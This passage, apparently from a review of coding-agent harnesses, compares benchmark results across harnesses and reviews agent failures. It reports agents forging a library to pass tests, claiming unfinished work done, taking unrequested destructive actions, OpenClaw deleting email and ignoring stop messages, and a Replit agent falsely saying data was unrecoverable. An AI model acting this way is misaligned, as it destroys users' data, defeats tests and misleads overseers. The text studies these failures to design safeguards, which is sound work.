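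On public leaderboards, the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6 that range from 58.0 percent in Claude Code to 79.8 percent in ForgeCode. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6 percent with Codex CLI. Teams choose their own settings for a leaderboard and can tune a harness to the benchmark, so these scores are better evidence of what a team achieved than of how its harness would perform elsewhere.

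#### Poor connections to the benchmark

A general-purpose harness needs an adapter, a piece of software that gives the agent each task and collects its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw with two adapters and the same model. The simple adapter made the model write out its changes as a patch, and 69 percent of those patches wouldn't apply to the project. The full adapter let the model edit files and then generated the patch from those edits. Switching from the simple adapter to the full one raised the success rate from 19.3 to 71.2 percent, a larger difference than any between harnesses in the study.

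#### Harnesses that improve automatically

A model can also rewrite a harness in response to test results. Zheng and colleagues used such a method, Meta-Harness, to improve GenericAgent, which gained between 2.8 and 6.6 points. They tuned and scored the new version on the same tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

Barbaste and colleagues describe a similar system by Lin and colleagues that started with only a shell and reached 71.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. A shell-only agent can already score well, so that figure doesn't show how much the system added. Barbaste and colleagues report that the result also transferred to other families of models, and that the gains came from tools, memory and the code between model and tools, with no gain from the system prompt alone.

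#### Models tuned to one harness

Developers of open models often train them on recorded sessions from one harness, usually OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tests what happens when users run these models in a different harness. The table shows SWE-bench Verified scores for two models trained on OpenHands sessions and for the models they started from.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
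|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when run in mini-SWE-agent instead of OpenHands. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, which usually couldn't interpret the model's tool-call format. Another model, trained on several formats, still lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent.

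Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training causes these losses, because the original models' scores vary less between harnesses. They do vary less in percentage points, but the original Qwen3-32B lost nearly three quarters of its successes in mini-SWE-agent, while SWE-Lego lost less than a third. For the trained models, the OpenHands figures also come from earlier reports, while the others come from the researchers' own runs. The table supports the narrower conclusion that training in one harness can help in others, but that the gain is unpredictable and a format mismatch can eliminate it.

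### Why the studies disagree

Variation between runs and the choice to compare only the highest and lowest scores could produce the 8-point gap that Vats and Golev found on 50 tasks, and part of the 5 to 9.5-point gap in Harness-Bench. They can't explain a 24-point gap over three runs, or a model that scores 39 points lower because it keeps calling the wrong tool and never starts the task.

The choice of harnesses also matters. Liu and Han compared three mature coding products, which all give the model a working shell and a reliable way to submit its fix. Zheng and colleagues included assistants and small projects not built mainly for repairing code. A harness can fail many tasks if a basic part doesn't work, but once those parts work, further improvements may help little with ordinary bug fixes.

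Lewis's context trimming greatly helped a model with a very small context window but made no difference to bug fixes with a large one. In Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. At least one of the other two harnesses solved only three of those 11, so better context handling would have raised mini-SWE-agent's score by at most 7 percentage points.

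Most of the remaining large effects are specific to one combination of model and harness, and they are more common with weaker models. Yao and colleagues found that the models with the highest average scores varied least between harnesses. The component studies of typed tools and bash showed a similar pattern, though not for every model. Stronger models are probably better at working around a missing tool or an unfamiliar format.

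Switching a capable model from one mature harness to another will probably change its success rate by a few points at most. For a small or specially trained model, the choice of harness could matter more than upgrading the model.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of harnesses should use exactly the same model version and reasoning setting. Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a translation layer, which could put it at a disadvantage, so Liu and Han also tested it with Claude Opus 5.5 directly. Claude Code did no better on the hard tasks that way.

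The tasks, starting files and network access also have to match. Dan and colleagues' main evaluation lets the agent contact only the model and removes the fix from the project's history. It then tests the agent's patch on a fresh copy of the project. This caught agents that had forged a missing software library outside their patch and would have passed in the original sandbox.

Researchers should check that the benchmark collected the agent's work properly before trusting a low score. Even in Dan and colleagues' careful setup, 13 runs failed because two harnesses used a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the tests did.

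Time and token limits are hard to make fair. Even with equal time limits, researchers have to say whether a run that times out with a correct patch counts as a success. Arjmandi found such a patch in 22 of 81 runs that had reached their limit. An equal limit on output tokens favors harnesses that write less. When Liu and Han applied one to runs that had already finished, scores that had been within 0.2 points of each other then ranged from 33.7 percent for mini-SWE-agent to 53.5 percent for Claude Code.

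The report should then include:

- the results for each model separately, with intervals and at least one rerun of each combination
- the number of runs that ended at a time, step, context or output limit
- the cost of all attempts, with cached input, new input and output counted separately, and the number of runs with no usage record
- the versions of the model, harness, tasks and test environment, which Gorinova and colleagues would make a condition of entering a leaderboard

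Comparing success rates takes at least one rerun, and detecting small differences takes many more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Few teams choosing a platform can afford that many. They can still compare costs on a few dozen of their own tasks, because a threefold difference in cost is much easier to detect than a 2-point difference in success rate.

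## Mistakes and damage without an attacker

Benchmark scores measure little of what else an agent changes while producing a patch. An agent can fix a bug and also delete an unrelated folder. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents involving AI agents of all kinds, including 67 with coding agents. It lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker grew much less, from 50 to 59. Some of that growth probably comes from more people using agents and reporting what went wrong. Of the 72 incidents that did harm outside a test or demonstration, 32 involved lost data, the most common harm.

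Four kinds of failure need no attacker, and each calls for a different safeguard.

| Failure | What can detect or limit it | What that can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong result reported as finished | An agent loop that requires a test before the run can end | Errors the tests don't cover |
| Work outside the request | The approval policy beforehand, the event log and list of changed files afterwards | Extra changes that look routine |
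| A destructive command | The approval policy and sandbox beforehand, checkpoints afterwards | Damage to things the agent has permission to change |
| A long unproductive run | Limits on steps, cost and time, and a stuck detector | An agent that keeps trying new bad ideas |

### Wrong results reported as finished

A wrong fix can pass an agent's own tests because the agent based both on the same misunderstanding of the bug. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which OpenHands tried to correct a wrong answer in polynomial division. The agent's tests gave the expected output, but the patch failed the project's test for division. Editing all the right files isn't strong evidence of success either. The three agents in the study did so in 59 to 81 percent of their failed runs, depending on the agent and benchmark.

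*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, with models ranging from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 500 tasks, 55 were not solved by any agent, and 12 of those needed a change of at most ten lines in one file. In ten of the 12, the best agent's main problem was judging where or how broadly to make the fix.

One of these bugs was in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, saving and reloading a chart doubled its recorded resolution each time. The official fix adds three lines to the file containing the code that saves the chart. The best agent found that file and understood the doubling, but it edited four other files to stop the display code from changing the resolution.

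Newer models have probably overcome some of these problems. The agent that scored 95.0 percent in mid-2026 left 25 tasks unsolved, so it must have solved at least 30 of the 55. Some of the rest may have tests that reject a reasonable alternative to the official fix.

Telling the model to write more tests may not help much. Rombaut cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which prompts that added or removed testing changed success rates by at most 2.6 percentage points. A harness could instead check each new test by running it on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the new code, where it should pass. Bouzenia and Pradel's *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that OpenHands sometimes skipped the first half of this check, writing tests to reproduce a bug without confirming that they revealed it.

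#### When reasoning and action differ

Bouzenia and Pradel also compared what agents wrote they would do with what they did next. They took 40 runs each from OpenHands and two research agents, RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover, and labeled the 2,822 steps by hand.

| Agent | Mismatched steps, successful runs | Mismatched steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
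| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 4.8% |

In one run, RepairAgent had a correct patch by the sixth step. It tried to refine the fix but submitted an empty patch, and the resulting confusion kept the run going until step 38.

A mismatch occurred in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and in only one of its ten successful ones. But the failed runs were longer, averaging 40 steps versus 22, so there were more chances for one to occur. The study can't show how often mismatches cause failure. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, and the other agents' runs also come from early versions, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

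A harness can compare some claims in an agent's final report with the event log, though it can't easily check the agent's reasoning. Hermes does something similar when it checks for fresh evidence that changed code works.

### Defects and the cost of review

An undetected mistake becomes a defect in the user's software. Fortune (2026) describes mistakes in AI-generated code as common and reports that Amazon held a "deep dive" meeting after a series of website outages. The timing alone doesn't show that AI-written code caused the outages.

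The benchmark failures show more clearly what a reviewer has to look for. The matplotlib patch was plausible, and a reviewer who read only the changed lines might not notice that the fix belonged elsewhere. They would need to understand how the library saves charts, which takes longer than checking that the code runs. Security flaws can be just as hard to see in a short patch. If an agent adds a page that lists a customer's orders, the page may pass every test and still show one customer's orders to another.

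Suppose an agent produces 40 patches a week, 90 percent of them correct, and each takes 20 minutes to review. The reviewer spends a little over 13 hours a week finding four bad patches. If the agent improves to 95 percent, the reviewer spends just as long and finds only two. A better agent therefore saves review time only if people review some patches less carefully, and they need a way to choose which ones.

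The harm a mistake could do is probably a better guide to how carefully to review a patch than the patch's length. A one-line change to the online shop's payment code deserves more attention than a long change to its help page. The harness can make review faster by showing which files changed, which tests ran after the last edit and whether any new test failed on the old code.

### Work outside the request

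An agent can solve the user's problem and still do something the user didn't want. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested for this with 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs on Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They looked for actions such as deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of credentials or rewriting settings that the user never mentioned. Their software recorded the agents' commands, so they didn't have to rely on the agents' reports.

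Each task came in two versions, with and without an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do. On Claude Code, removing the statement raised the rate of unrequested actions from 0.0 to 17.1 percent, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). That review suggests that the agent responds to the statement itself instead of working out the limits from the task. This may be true, but a person would probably also make fewer mistakes with clearer instructions. A benchmark that includes the limits in every prompt may therefore miss the problem entirely.

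OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had a substantially lower rate than the other three harnesses. Asking lets the user refuse extra work but makes unattended jobs harder.

Some extra changes are necessary, such as updating the code that calls a renamed function. The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) separate these from expansions of the task and from destructive shortcuts. An agent gets a more lenient grade if it asked first, or if the action is reversible and the agent clearly reported it and explained how to undo it. A long series of small unrequested changes counts against the agent.

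A user can reduce the risk by stating the limits in the prompt, for example by telling the agent to change only the shipping calculator. But compaction may drop that instruction in a long session. A harness rule that makes other folders read-only, including to shell commands, would still apply. Afterwards, the list of changed files can reveal edits outside the calculator, but not an unwanted change inside the calculator or a message sent to another service.

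### Long unproductive runs

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues measured the difference for three open agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, counting each thought, action and result as a separate step.

| Agent | Model | Extra length of failed runs, Lite | Extra length of failed runs, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.6% | 18.5% |
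| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.0% | 82.5% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4o on Lite, Devstral Medium on Verified | 56.6% | 50.7% |

Each agent used a different model, so the table can't show which harness is better at giving up. It also doesn't account for task difficulty. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so failed runs would be longer even if the agents never got stuck.

Mehtiyev and Assunção repeated the comparison with newer models and found that failed runs were again longer for all 19 agents, by 14 to 112 percent. But when they compared different agents on the same task, which holds difficulty constant, failed runs were shorter, averaging 39.6 steps compared with 44.0 for successful ones.

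This second comparison has a different weakness, because better agents may take more steps to read and test the code. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same agent spent longer on a given task. Together, though, they weaken the case for treating a long run as a sign of failure.

Mehtiyev and Assunção propose watching the first ten steps instead. Agents that read more code before their first edit generally solved more tasks, and agents that edited heavily at the start solved fewer. But each agent tended to start the same way on every task. Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent, for instance, began editing at once. Early editing may therefore be a sign of a weak agent, but it may not show which of that agent's runs will fail.

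Exact repetition is also a limited warning sign. Bouzenia and Pradel found that RepairAgent repeated its previous action in 11.3 percent of consecutive pairs in failed runs and 5.3 percent in successful ones. For OpenHands, the figures were only 1.3 and 0.5 percent. A stuck detector that looks for identical actions would have found little to detect in most of OpenHands' failures.

Failed attempts can still use a lot of resources. Rombaut cites SWE-Effi, a 2025 study of five harnesses and three models, in which they used up to four times as much as successful ones. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's larger collection, the 55 tasks that no agent solved made up 11 percent of the tasks and took 12.4 percent of all computing, only slightly more than average per task.

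A sensible cost limit therefore depends mainly on how much a fix is worth to the user.

### Two accidents with open platforms

Most evidence about accidents comes from people who chose to report them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) confirmed 547 safety problems among 16,586 issues that users filed about 13 code models and six agent frameworks. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examined 30 public cases in which people lost control of a coding agent. Reports like these can show how an accident happened, but not how often accidents happen per session.

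#### Gemini CLI overwrites a folder of files

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI to move files into a new folder on a Windows computer. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*.

Gupta's technical analysis attributes the damage to the Windows `move` command, which renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist. The first file therefore took the missing folder's name, and each later file replaced the one before it until only the last remained.

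The agent had permission to move and overwrite Gupta's files, but nothing required it to confirm that the folder existed before moving them. Listing the destination after trying to create it would have revealed the error. The harness could also have stopped the sequence when the first command failed, or used a move operation that does not overwrite existing files. An approval prompt would have been less reliable, because each `move` command looks harmless by itself.

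The agent looked for the files in the folder that had never existed and couldn't restore them. Every file but the last was lost from that location, though it's unclear from the published accounts whether Gupta had copies elsewhere.

The same kind of accident has happened with closed products. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a Cursor user describes a renaming script that used bash regex features in zsh and overwrote the files. The user found no local snapshots, and the reply on Cursor's forum suggested looking for copies in cloud storage or on the original camera or phone.

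#### OpenClaw deletes email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her real inbox. She had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. This instruction had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. Yue, quoted by Willison (2026), says the agent lost her original instruction at that point. It then started deleting emails.

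Her screenshot shows four messages over about three minutes, first asking what the agent was doing and then telling it to stop. The commands continued. The screenshot doesn't show whether the harness held her messages until the current turn ended or whether the model received them and carried on. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer where it was running. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it by killing its processes.

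The agent had permission to delete mail, but the requirement to ask first existed only in the conversation. Read-only access would have let it suggest deletions but not make them. Requiring separate approval for each batch of deletions would have protected the inbox even after compaction. The harness also needed a remote stop control that ended the process without relying on the model to obey.

Fortune (2026) reports that Yue later called it a "rookie mistake". Her test was reasonable, but the small inbox never triggered the process that removed her instruction. A better test would have used a copy of a large inbox.

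At least one of the commands was meant to move old emails to the trash. Email services often keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have been able to recover them, but her posts don't show whether she could.

### Checkpoints, work trees and backups

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the project that the user can restore if the agent makes a mistake. It usually has to exist before the damage occurs.

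OpenCode creates its checkpoints with a shadow Git repository. Git normally stores a project's history in a folder inside the project. OpenCode records the project's files in a second, separate store as the agent works, which keeps these temporary records out of the project's own history. If the user undoes a request, OpenCode can compare the current files with the earlier record and restore the old contents.

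This works for many changes made through the shell as well as those made with the editing tools, because Git compares the files themselves. But Git normally skips files that the project tells it to ignore, such as `.env` or a local database, so a shadow repository that follows the same rules can't restore them. The shadow repository also doesn't cover files outside the project.

A Git worktree lets the user test the agent's changes in a separate copy of the project's tracked files and delete the copy if the changes are bad. But a worktree doesn't confine the agent to that copy, and it shares the project's Git history, so a command run there can delete a branch that another person needs.

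Backups cover more, including ignored files and sometimes the whole computer. Their main drawback is age, since restoring last night's backup loses everything the user did that day. The agent shouldn't have permission to delete them. If the same credential controls the shop's database and its backups, one mistaken command could delete both.

Users should try restoring something before they need to, because undo may not work. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reports that the undo function in Google's closed Antigravity editor restored nothing after a script emptied the files. Someone replied on the forum that they couldn't reproduce the problem.

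An agent isn't a reliable source on whether lost data can be recovered. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit destroyed the data of a user, Jason Lemkin, then told him that restoring the database was impossible. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and it worked.

#### What restoring files can't undo

| Action | What restoring the project leaves in place | What can help |
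|---|---|---|
| Changing a shared database | The changed or deleted records | A database backup, or a test copy for the agent to work on |
| Sending a message | The recipient's copy | Saving drafts for a person to send |
| Publishing a package | Copies that other people have downloaded | Withdrawing the version and releasing a corrected one |
| Uploading a password or API key | Copies outside the project | Replacing the password or key |

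Database changes can be hard to reverse even with a good backup. Suppose the agent deletes the shop's customer addresses at noon and somebody notices at three. Restoring a backup from just before noon would bring back the addresses but erase three hours of new orders. The shop would have to recover the addresses without losing the new orders, which takes more work than restoring a folder.

Restoring only the code can make things worse. If the agent renamed a column in the database and updated the shop's code to match, undoing the code change would leave the old code querying a column name that no longer exists. The agent should write and test a way to reverse the database change before making it.

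Sent messages are even harder to undo. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that another OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages. Restoring a checkpoint on the sender's computer can't remove them from other people's phones. Before an agent sends a message, the harness should show the user the exact recipients and text and require approval.
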